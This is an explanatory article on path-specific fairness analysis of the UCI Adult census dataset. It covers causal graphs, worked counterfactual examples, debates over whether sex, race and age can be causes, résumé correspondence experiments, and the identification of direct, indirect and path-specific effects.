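# Path-specific fairness analysis: testing whether a learned causal graph links outcomes to sex, race or age

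## What a path-specific fairness analysis asks

Path-specific fairness analysis, a branch of research on algorithmic fairness, studies how a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, affects an outcome, such as a person's income or a lender's decision. The attribute may act directly, as when an employer pays women less for the same job, or through intermediate steps such as schooling and occupation. Analysts draw the possible routes as a diagram of causes, estimate how much of the effect runs along each route, and judge which routes are unfair. When they don't know the right diagram, they may try to learn it from data.

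Much of this work uses one dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. Each record gives 14 variables for one person: age, sex, race, native country, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, relationship within the household, class of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses and a survey weight. A label marks whether the person's income was above $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, and found the dataset in more than 300 papers on fairness. The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000 and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of all earners and the 89th percentile among women.

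Men in the file earned more than $50,000 far more often than women did. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification Without Discrimination*, counted 32,650 men and 16,192 women and found a gap of 19.45 percentage points between their high-income rates. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, reported that the women's rate was 0.36 times the men's. Together, these figures imply rates of about 30% for men and 11% for women.

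Those numbers don't show the cause. Employers may have paid women less for the same work, women may have worked in different occupations or for fewer hours, and the survey may have sampled a different segment of women than of men. An income gap can also look different within a subgroup. *PLUTO* (2014), a paper on a statistical method, examined a survey coded in the same categories of race and marital status, in which 62% of the male workers were married but only 15% of the female workers were. Among those married to a civilian, 47% of the women had a high income, against 45% of the men. This doesn't establish that marriage explains the gap, or that nothing is wrong. Whether it makes sense to compare only married people depends on how marriage, sex and income affect one another, which a causal graph is meant to show.

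### A small causal graph

A causal graph has variables as its nodes and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. It has no cycles, so nobody can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. Five of the Adult variables make a graph small enough to hold in the head:

- sex → education, occupation, income
- age → education, occupation, income
- education → occupation, income
- occupation → income

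*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses nearly the same graph, but with employment status instead of occupation. For the Adult dataset, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a larger graph that adds nationality and marital status and combines class of employer, occupation and hours into one node. Chiappa and Gillam assumed this graph rather than learning it from the data.

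A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. In this graph, four directed paths lead from sex to income: sex → income, sex → education → income, sex → occupation → income, and sex → education → occupation → income. Education and occupation are mediators, meaning variables on a directed path between the attribute and the outcome. The first path is direct only relative to the variables the graph includes. This graph omits weekly hours, so the arrow from sex to income represents both unequal pay and unequal hours.

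Age confounds the relationship between education and income because it affects both, so people with more schooling differ in income from people with less partly because they differ in age. Age does not cause sex, but it can contribute to the income gap between the sexes if the men in the data happen to be older than the women. Okanović and colleagues call this contribution the spurious effect because it does not follow a directed path from sex.

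A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as education, which has arrows from sex and age. Unlike controlling for a confounder, which removes a misleading association, comparing only people with the same value of a collider can create an association between causes that are unrelated in the whole population. Suppose that women and older people both had less schooling on average. Then among people who left school early, the men will tend to be older than the women, because men's short schooling is more often explained by their age.

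The same thing can happen before anyone analyzes the data. The extraction rules for Adult keep only people over 16 who reported working more than zero hours a week. If sex and earning power both affect who takes paid work, the file will show an association between them that need not exist in the general population. The marriage figures from *PLUTO* may reflect similar selection. The married share is four times as high among men as among women, so most of the married men's wives must be missing from the survey.

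### One person, three steps

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others, but not by how much. A structural causal model also specifies the amounts. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) defines the model as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables (the "noise"), and one equation per observed variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its noise.

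An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value, such as setting everyone's education to 16 years, and leaves the others unchanged. This is different from selecting the people who already have 16 years of education, because those people also differ from the rest in age and sex, which affect their incomes too.

A counterfactual applies an intervention to one person while keeping that person's noise unchanged. For example, the person might be a woman of 40 with 14 years of education, a job that scores 55 on an occupational scale, and an income of $46,000. The equations below are invented for illustration, with sex coded 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

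| Variable | Equation | Her value | Her noise | Value with sex changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (years) | 15 − sex − 0.05 × age + noise | 14 | +2 | 15 |
| Occupation (score) | 10 + 3 × education − 5 × sex + 0.1 × age + noise | 55 | +4 | 63 |
| Income ($1,000s) | 1 + education + 0.4 × occupation − 3 × sex + 0.2 × age + noise | 46 | +4 | 53.2 |

The first step is to infer her noise. The education equation predicts 12 years for a woman of 40, and she has 14, so her education noise is +2. The same subtraction gives +4 for occupation and +4 for income. The second step is to change her sex from 1 to 0, keeping her age and all three noise terms the same. The third is to recompute education, then occupation with the new education, then income with both new values. Her income rises to $53,200, which moves her from below Adult's $50,000 threshold to above it.

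Of the $7,200 difference, $3,000 comes through the direct arrow, $1,000 through education alone, $2,000 through occupation alone, and $1,200 through education and then occupation. These amounts add up to the total because the equations are simple. In general, they need more careful definitions. If her sex had changed along the direct arrow only, she would have earned $49,000 and stayed below the high-income line. So the choice of paths can determine whether the analysis finds that her sex kept her out of the high-income group.

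Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals rest on assumptions that no data can test. Suppose that the noise in income enters with a minus sign for men, so that whatever raises this woman's pay by $4,000 would lower it by $4,000 if she were a man. If the noise is symmetric around zero, this change would not affect the observed data, the results of any experiment or the average effect of sex on income. But her own counterfactual income would be $45,200, less than she earns now. Claims about groups are therefore more secure than claims about what would have happened to her.

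### Income, and predictions of income

A fairness claim about the Adult dataset can concern how income arose in the American labour market of 1994, what a model predicts about a person, or what a bank decides based on that prediction. People often confuse these. Loftus and colleagues write Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, and the distinction affects which arrows belong in the causal graph. A model that does not take sex as an input has no direct arrow from sex to Ŷ, even if the arrow from sex to Y is strong.

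Removing sex from a model's inputs does not make its predictions independent of sex. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset and found a gap of 16.48 points between its predictions for men and for women with sex as an input, and 16.65 points without it. The other variables still carry information about sex, such as relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife".

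A model's predictions can also be more unequal than the incomes in the data. Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model, and in all four the ratio of women's predicted high-income rate to men's fell below the 0.36 in the data. A model that predicts high incomes too rarely for everybody can lower this ratio while also shrinking the difference between the two rates. The decision tree's difference of 16.48 points, compared with 19.45 in the data, is therefore consistent with their finding.

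Counterfactual fairness requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been had their sensitive attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) stresses that this criterion began as a constraint on predictors. The paper says the same constraint can be applied to a real outcome, but that whether it is objectionable for the attribute to appear in that outcome's equation must be justified separately for each problem. Okanović and colleagues likewise distinguish detecting bias in existing outcomes from building fair predictors and from designing fair decisions.

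The Adult dataset contains no decisions about people, so researchers supply one. Besse and colleagues imagine a bank assessing credit risk. In a walkthrough, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) imagines a company choosing whom to offer a premium credit card. Removing the effect of sex from such a model would change who gets the offer without changing what anyone earned.

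An accurate record of earnings also doesn't settle whether they were fair, since a survey could record every woman's salary correctly even if discrimination had lowered some of them. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish statistical bias, where the data misrepresent the world, from societal bias, where the data accurately record objectionable social arrangements.

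### Why group statistics cannot separate the paths

Demographic parity, the most common statistical test of fairness, checks whether a model selects men and women at equal rates. It gives only one rate per group, so it can't separate the effects of the four directed paths in the small graph. In the invented equations, the average gap would be the same if the four smaller effects were replaced by a direct penalty of $7,200 and sex had no other effect.

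Equal rates can also mislead. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a hypothetical company where female employees perform better, which raises their pay, while an executive's subconscious bias raises men's pay. The two effects cancel, so the total effect of gender on salary is zero despite the direct discrimination.

More detailed statistics help only if the analyst already knows how to use them. Loftus and colleagues recount that in autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women, yet the rates within each department were roughly equal. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments. Comparing applicants within departments makes sense because department choice lies on a path from sex to admission. If a hidden cause of admission had also influenced department choice, department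 choice would have been a collider, and the same comparison could have created an association or concealed one. Okanović and colleagues argue that a purely statistical approach cannot attribute a disparity to its mechanisms, even with infinite data. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, reaches the same conclusion about educational tests.

### From a graph to a verdict

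Suppose now that an analyst has run a causal discovery algorithm, which learns a graph from data, and that the recovered graph has a path from sex to income. To get from there to a charge of unfairness takes an argument:

1. Changing the attribute is a well-defined supposition.
2. Given the graph, the analyst can compute the effect along each path from the data.
3. A fairness criterion forbids effects along certain of those paths.
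4. The recovered graph has the right paths.

Therefore, if the computed effect along a forbidden path is not zero, the outcome is unfair in the way stated.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. In the worked example, changing a woman's sex meant typing 0 in place of 1, but what that change would represent in her life is much less clear. A single unmeasured confounder can make the computation in the second premise fail. Chiappa and Gillam show cases where no amount of data on the measured variables is enough to determine the effect along a path.

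The third premise is a moral or legal judgement that cannot be derived from the data. The path-dependent definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) starts from a set of paths that someone has assumed to be unfair. Deciding which paths are unfair can be hard. For example, CDEI treats weekly working hours as a legitimate reason for selecting men and women at different rates, but concedes that they may reflect social pressure on women to stay at home with children.

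Simulations can test only the fourth premise. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) builds an artificial graph on Adult's variables, with a direct arrow from sex to income and a path through education and occupation, so that a recovered graph can be checked against it. The real records have no known correct graph for this comparison. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) imposes a causal order on the Adult variables, with age, sex, race and native country first, to keep its algorithms from assigning high confidence to unrealistic arrows.

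Some researchers infer bias directly from a learned graph. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) learned a Bayesian network from the Adult dataset. The arrows in such a network encode statistical dependence and need not be causal. They allowed no arrows out of income, the outcome. Under their rule, any direct or indirect edge from a protected attribute to the outcome allows one to infer that the dataset is biased with respect to that attribute. The rule doesn't separate fair paths from unfair ones, and it accepts the learned arrows as given. In the Adult graph, arrows ran from sex to education and from education to income, which is plausible, but another ran from sex to race. Sex doesn't cause race, so that arrow can only reflect an association in the data, and the learning procedure doesn't show which other arrows also reflect only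 associations.

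## Whether sex, race or age can be treated as a cause

In the worked example, changing the woman's sex from 1 to 0 could mean that she was conceived with a Y chromosome, that her parents raised her as a boy, or that she put a man's name on her latest job application. These changes would have different consequences for her schooling, occupation and pay. On one influential view, none of them makes sex a cause of her income.

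### No causation without manipulation

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a cause on a person as the difference between the person's outcome under a treatment and their outcome under the alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes, but both must be possible. In Holland's view, sex and race fail this condition because they are attributes. A woman could have a different sex only by changing in such a way that she would "no longer be the same unit". Her income as a man is therefore undefined, and so is the effect of her sex on her income.

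Holland compared three explanations of a good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, since the teacher could have withheld the coaching. "She did well because she studied" is a borderline case, because an experimenter can't quite impose a voluntary activity. "She did well because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men on average. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin used the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this restriction. The manipulation need only be possible in principle, even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical.

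In the small Adult graph, this rule removes every arrow that starts at sex. Holland called an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless". The arrow from education to income can stay, because the schooling a person receives can be a cause. But the income gap between men and women would be only an association, so a path-specific analysis would have no effect to divide among paths.

### Causes that nobody can manipulate

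In *Is race a cause?*, the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi (2013) rejects two steps in this argument. The first is that every cause must have an effect of the kind Holland defined. A child's achievement in primary school affects which secondary schools admit the child, but by Holland's test it can't cause the choice of secondary school, because nobody could assign achievement as a treatment. This objection supports the claim that race is a cause, but it does little to support path-specific analysis, which relies on the counterfactuals that Holland thought were undefined.

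Marcellesi's more useful objection is that Holland's definition requires only that a person could have been of another race, which may be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. He adds that such an experiment is conceivable. If race depends on biological and environmental factors, an experimenter could assign both at random 30 days after conception by genetically engineering embryos and swapping them between mothers. Marcellesi calls this experiment morally objectionable and presumably impossible with present technology, but Holland's phrase "in principle" allows for that. He concedes that the experiment would not assign race if race depends on who a person's biological parents are.

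Even if the experiment makes sense, comparing the two groups would give only the total effect of race. A change so soon after conception could alter everything that follows, so the comparison wouldn't show how much of the effect ran through separate paths such as schooling.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, argued in 2018 that a structural causal model can define the effect of race or gender without a physical manipulation (Lewis, 2026, *Non-Manipulable Causes*). The analyst makes the change in the model instead, as in the worked example. On this view, every arrow in the graph and every claim about paths can stay, but the meaning of the change is vague. One analyst may take "had she been a man" to mean different chromosomes and another a different upbringing, and they could write identical equations without noticing that they disagree.

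In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) takes a position between Holland's and Pearl's. He suggests that claims about the effects of a property nobody can manipulate are often unclear and need disambiguating. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* is more cautious, arguing that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause because race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause.

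### When an effect is part of the category

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, agrees with Holland's critics that the difficulty of manipulating race is irrelevant. The title of Kohler-Hausmann (2019), *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat him as a white man. She objects that manipulations like this change only the signs of race, such as skin colour. According to the constructivist theory, which she says most academics and judges profess, racial categories are products of slavery, segregation, immigration law and similar practices rather than biological facts, and institutions still maintain them. If those practices are part of what race is, two people can't be identical in every respect except race.

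Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, developed this into an objection to causal graphs. A causal graph represents each variable's dependence on its causes as a separate mechanism, which an analyst can alter without changing the others. This assumption, called modularity, lets an analyst change sex while holding education fixed and call the result a direct effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails where one variable partly constitutes another, meaning that it helps make the other what it is. In the Northern Hemisphere, August is a summer month by definition, so it doesn't cause summer. Similarly, belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it would be odd to estimate the effect of being Catholic "apart from" that belief.

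They apply this to the Berkeley admissions data, where the usual graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department and arrows from both to admission. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so it can't also be a separate effect of sex. They compare sex discrimination with the case of an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes and rejects applicants who have them. That would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it wouldn't be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. Sex has social significance because of the same patterns that the graph represents as indirect effects. An analyst who imagines a world without those patterns, and then looks for discrimination along the direct arrow, has removed what made the direct effect discriminatory.

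The relationship variable in the Adult dataset fits this argument because "Wife" means a married woman, so sex is part of the value's definition rather than a cause of it. If an analyst changes a wife's sex and holds relationship fixed, the result is a male wife, which the definition rules out. Years of education are a harder case. Men and women can both have 14 years of schooling, and they acquire it long after birth, as we would expect if it were an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for deciding which features constitute a category, so their argument counts against some arrows but doesn't settle others.

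It also matters whether the analyst is changing one person or a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can reject papal infallibility and skip Mass. Likewise, the worked example changes one woman and leaves the labour market, including its ideas about women, as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that analysts study individuals to learn about the category, and that the features can't be separated at the level of the category. This answer has force against questions such as how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, but less against the claim that a particular employer would have paid this woman more.

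The constructivist objection seems to apply to path-specific analysis too, even though the method includes effects that run through other attributes as well as the direct effect. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, the analyst still switches race between white and Black at the top of the diagram and traces the effects down through it.

### Perceived attributes and bundles

Another way to make the supposition definite is to change what the attribute node stands for. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying a decision-maker's perception of race or sex instead of the trait itself. An experimenter can vary what an employer believes about an applicant. The treatment also occurs at the moment of perception, so nothing the applicant did earlier can be a consequence of it.

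In the graph, a node for perceived sex now points to the employer's decision. Education changes from a mediator to a background variable that the analyst holds constant. The analyst can still make claims about how an employer treats otherwise similar applicants, but not about the path from sex through education. If one employer's salary decision had produced the $7,200 difference in the worked example, only the direct $3,000 would count as an effect of perceived sex. To account for the other $4,200, the analyst would have to study the earlier decisions of schools and employers one by one.

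Marcellesi raises three difficulties with replacing race with perceived race as the cause. He finds the move ad hoc, because the same reasoning would replace work experience with perceived work experience. That consequence seems easy to accept, since employers do act on what they believe about experience. He also asks whose perception matters when many employers set wages. This is a serious problem for the Adult dataset, because a year's income can reflect many people's decisions and the file records none of their perceptions. Finally, an employer who judges race by skin colour will treat some people according to a race they don't belong to, and Marcellesi doubts that this is racial discrimination.

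The choice of definition has legal consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that causal inference researchers mostly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and commonly equate that effect with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If the two are equivalent, studies of the effect of perceived race could establish or discredit a claim of discrimination in court.

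Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements instead. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among them. A researcher can then expose a decision-maker to a racial cue, or compare people of the same race who differ in an element that can change, such as where they live. The single node for race in the causal graph becomes several nodes, each with its own arrows. Neighbourhood, which an ordinary path analysis would treat as a mediator, becomes part of the attribute. This approach accepts part of the constructivist argument and still allows causal claims about particular elements. But it leaves no single effect of race to divide among paths, and the effects of the elements need not add up to such an effect.

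The political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses the approach, but in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014) he suggests that researchers are manipulating only the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, not race itself or its elements. That may be enough for policy. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) argues that an estimated effect of race can be a starting point for finding the mechanisms that produce racial disparities, and that policies can then act on those mechanisms.

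### Experiments with names on job applications

Pearl illustrated his account of discrimination with the legal test of whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, reports the constructivist objection that this test treats race as skin type alone. Correspondence experiments apply a version of this test. Researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names that signal race or sex, and count the replies.

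Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They chose names that were distinctively Black or white in Massachusetts birth records and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, whose race people in Chicago didn't reliably recognise. The résumés sent to one employer were not identical, but they assigned the names at random, so qualifications were the same on average for both groups of names.

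In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report a much larger experiment that began in 2019. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sending up to eight applications for each job in pairs, with one Black name and one white name in each pair. They also randomised the applicants' sex and age.

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
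|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Openings | More than 1,300 advertisements | 11,114 jobs |
| Reply counted | Callback or email for an interview | Any contact within 30 days |
| Rate for white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Rate for Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Racial gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap between women and men | Not significant in sales jobs | Almost exactly zero |

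In the earlier experiment, a white name helped applicants about as much as eight more years of work experience. In the later one, the average effect of sex was near zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the effect varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The effect also depended on race. A female name slightly raised the contact rate for white applicants and slightly lowered it for Black applicants, a difference of 1.4 points. Sex can therefore affect individual applications even when its average effect is zero.

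Because names are assigned at random, nothing about the applicant or the employer influences them, so no confounder can explain the gap. The experiments identify the average direct effect of signalled race or sex on one employer's decision to make contact, given the qualifications on the application. Researchers can use the same design to audit language models that screen résumés.

The researchers gave Black and white applicants equivalent schooling and work histories, so the design leaves out any earlier effect of race, such as on who gets a degree or a first job. It also leaves out what happens after an employer first contacts an applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that they can't convert callbacks into job offers or wages, and that their study misses people who find work through social networks. So the near-zero average gap between men and women in the later experiment doesn't show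 that the direct arrow from sex to income in the Adult graph is zero. Employers could contact men and women equally often and still pay them differently.

It is not certain what employers infer from a name. Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference in contact rates among first names associated with the same race and sex, which suggests that employers responded mainly to race and sex and not to other associations of particular names. But employers may also infer other things from race. Leavitt (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, argues that existing experiments may be unable to separate these inferences from a response to race as such, because decision-makers see the racial cue and the information meant to rule out other explanations at different times. This may matter little legally, since Kline and colleagues point out that an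 employer influenced by perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment whatever the motive.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that these gaps exist but objects to how they are interpreted. If an employer reads the rest of an application differently because of the name, the two applicants differ in more than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found weak evidence of this. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names and 0.51 points for Black names, but the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

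### Age

Nobody can assign a person's age, but Holland's argument about identity is weaker for age than for sex or race, because the same person is 30 at one time and 40 at another. In the graph, arrows run out of age but not into it, since schooling, jobs and marriage cannot change when someone was born.

Supposing that she is 30 instead of 40 in 1994 could mean either that she has lived ten fewer years or that she was born ten years later and went to school in a different decade. In the invented equations, each year of age lowers education by 0.05 years. Growing older can't take away schooling already completed, so this must be an effect of when people were born. In a survey from a single year, such as Adult, age and year of birth carry the same information, so the data can't separate their effects. Surveys from several years help only partly, because age always equals the survey year minus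 the year of birth.

Correspondence experiments avoid the ambiguity by varying only the age that the employer sees. Kline and colleagues gave applicants dates of birth implying ages from 22 to 58, and found that those over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back. They assigned work histories of two or three jobs independently of age, so the older applicants lacked the longer records that many real ones would have. The gap therefore excludes any advantage from that experience.

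## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

An analyst who has the right causal graph and an agreed meaning for changing a person's sex still has to calculate the effect along each path. This was easy for the woman in the worked example because the example supplied the equations. Survey records list people's schooling, jobs and incomes without the equations, and each person appears as only one sex. The analyst therefore has to define the effect along a path and find a way to compute it from these records, which is impossible for some paths.

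### One mediator

The simplest graph has an attribute A, a mediator M and an outcome Y, with the arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y. Let A be sex, coded 1 for men and 0 for women (the reverse of the worked example). Let M be whether a person has a degree and Y whether they have a high income, both coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y(1) is then the outcome a person would have as a man, and M(0) is the degree status the same person would have as a woman.

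Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, put one counterfactual inside another. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of someone whom employers treat as a man but who has the degree status they would have had as a woman. With E[ ] for an average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a rate, the basic quantities are:

| Quantity | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | E[Y among men] − E[Y among women] | Difference between the high-income rates of actual men and actual women |
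| Total effect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | Change in the rate if everyone were a man instead of a woman |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | Change if everyone were a man but kept the degree status they would have as a woman |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | Change if everyone were a woman but had the degree status they would have as a man |

Pearl interprets direct and indirect effects as answers to policy questions. In his hiring example, with men as the reference group, the direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications instead.

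"Natural" means that each person has the degree status they would have had in one of the two situations. An analyst could also give everyone a degree and then compare men with women, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at any value leaves the arrow from sex to income in place.

If sex, degree and income have no common causes, the analyst can compute both natural effects from ordinary records:

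- Direct effect = sum over m of (E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]) × P(M=m | A=0)
- Indirect effect = sum over m of E[Y | A=0, M=m] × (P(M=m | A=1) − P(M=m | A=0))

The direct effect formula compares men and women with the same degree status and weights each comparison by how common that status is among women. The indirect effect formula keeps women's income rates and changes only the share of people with degrees. If a measured variable such as age is a confounder, the analyst applies both formulas within each age group and averages the results over the population.

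Take these invented rates:

| | Share with a degree | High-income rate with a degree | High-income rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The men's overall rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the women's is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. With no confounding, the total effect equals the observed gap, 0.16. Men have an advantage of 0.10 whether or not they have a degree, so the direct effect is 0.10. A degree adds 0.3 to a woman's chance of a high income, and men's degree rate is 0.2 higher, so the indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

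### Why the parts may not add up

If the rate for men with a degree rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the men's overall rate becomes 0.44 and the total effect becomes 0.22. The direct effect rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. The indirect effect stays at 0.06 because its formula uses only women's income rates. The two effects sum to 0.20, which is 0.02 less than the total effect.

The missing 0.02 comes from an interaction. A degree now adds 0.4 to a man's chance of a high income but only 0.3 to a woman's. Multiplying this difference of 0.1 by the difference of 0.2 in degree rates gives 0.02. The interaction arises only when people have both men's degree rate and men's pay, and each natural effect changes just one of these.

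To get an identity that always holds, add and subtract E[Y(1, M(0))] in the definition of the total effect:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = (E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]) − (E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(1)])

The first bracket is the direct effect of changing from woman to man. The second is the indirect effect of the reverse change, where everyone stays a man but gets the degree status they would have as a woman. So the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, E[Y(1, M(0))] is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the reverse indirect effect is 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08. The total effect is therefore 0.14 − (−0.08) = 0.22.

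Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, here 0.06 + 0.16. The direct arrow accounts for 73% of the total in this split and 64% in the earlier one, and both splits are correct. The data can't determine which split to use, so saying that some percentage of a gap is "direct" means little without naming the reference group. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, Robins and Greenland had already defined a pair of effects in 1992 that sum to the total. Their "pure direct effect" is Pearl's natural direct effect, and their "total indirect effect" includes the interaction, which makes it 0.08 in the example.

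An interaction can even hide the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug. Yet the treatment cures the patient. Similarly, suppose an employer promotes only men with degrees, and a woman without a degree would have had one if she were a man. Her direct and indirect effects are both zero, although she would have been promoted if she were a man. Computing the effects of the reverse change, from man to woman, as well would reveal this.

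### Two mediators and four paths

The small Adult graph has a second mediator, occupation, written O. Education affects occupation, so O depends on both sex and M, and four paths lead from sex to income. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, define one effect per path by starting with everyone as a man and changing one path at a time to the value it would carry for a woman:

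| Outcome | Path just changed |
|---|---|
| Y(1, M(1), O(1, M(1))) | None |
| Y(0, M(1), O(1, M(1))) | sex → income |
| Y(0, M(0), O(1, M(1))) | sex → education → income |
| Y(0, M(0), O(1, M(0))) | sex → education → occupation → income |
| Y(0, M(0), O(0, M(0))) | sex → occupation → income |

Each path's effect is the average fall in the outcome from the row above. These four effects always sum to the total effect, but if the variables interact, changing the paths in another order gives different numbers. In Pearl's general definition, which covers any set of paths, the changed value of the attribute passes along the chosen arrows, and every other arrow carries the value it would have carried without the change.

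In a linear model without interactions, the order doesn't matter. The analyst multiplies the coefficients along each path to get its effect, then adds the effects to get the total. In the worked example, changing from woman to man adds one year of education, a year of education adds three points of occupational score, and each point adds $400 of income. The path sex → education → occupation → income therefore contributes 1 × 3 × $400 = $1,200. The other three effects are calculated the same way, and the four add up to the $7,200 difference.

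### The recanting witness

The outcome Y(0, M(0), O(1, M(1))) uses the education a person would have as a woman, M(0), for education's direct effect on income, and the education they would have as a man, M(1), for its effect on occupation. To average this outcome over a population, the analyst has to know how many people would have a degree in both cases, only as a man, only as a woman, or in neither case. The data give the degree rates of men and of women, but not the sizes of these four groups.

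In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable a recanting witness if a chosen path runs through it to the outcome while another path from it to the outcome is left out. The variable may then have to take different values along the two paths. They proved that the effect along the chosen paths is then impossible to determine, even from every possible experiment on the measured variables. If there is no recanting witness, and no hidden variable affects two or more of the measured ones, the effect can be computed. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) adds that a recanting witness for the chosen paths is also one for the remaining paths, so computing the effect along the remaining paths first doesn't help.

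The smallest graph with this problem is kite-shaped and has four arrows: sex → education, education → occupation, education → income, and occupation → income. Avin and colleagues used two models on this graph in their proof. In both models, with the variables renamed to match this example, two-thirds of men and one-third of women have degrees. People have a skilled job exactly when they have a degree. Anyone with a degree or a skilled job has a high income, and anyone with neither has a 50% chance of a high income.

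The models differ in how individuals would respond to a change of sex. In one, everyone's degree status switches: two-thirds of people would have a degree only as men, and one-third only as women. In the other, a third of people would have a degree only as men, a third would have one as either sex, and a third would never have one. No experiment on sex, education or occupation could tell these models apart, but they have different path-specific effects. The last column gives a substitute that Le and colleagues study:

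| Path | Everyone switches | One in three switches | Recanting twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex → education → income | −1/6 | 0 | 1/18 |
| sex → education → occupation → income | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| Both paths together | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The second row comes from giving people the degree they would have as women and the job they would have as men. If everyone switches, each person has either the degree or the job, so everyone has a high income. If only one in three switches, the third who never have a degree get a high income half the time, and the rate is 5/6. The rate for women is 2/3 in both models, so the effects are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6.

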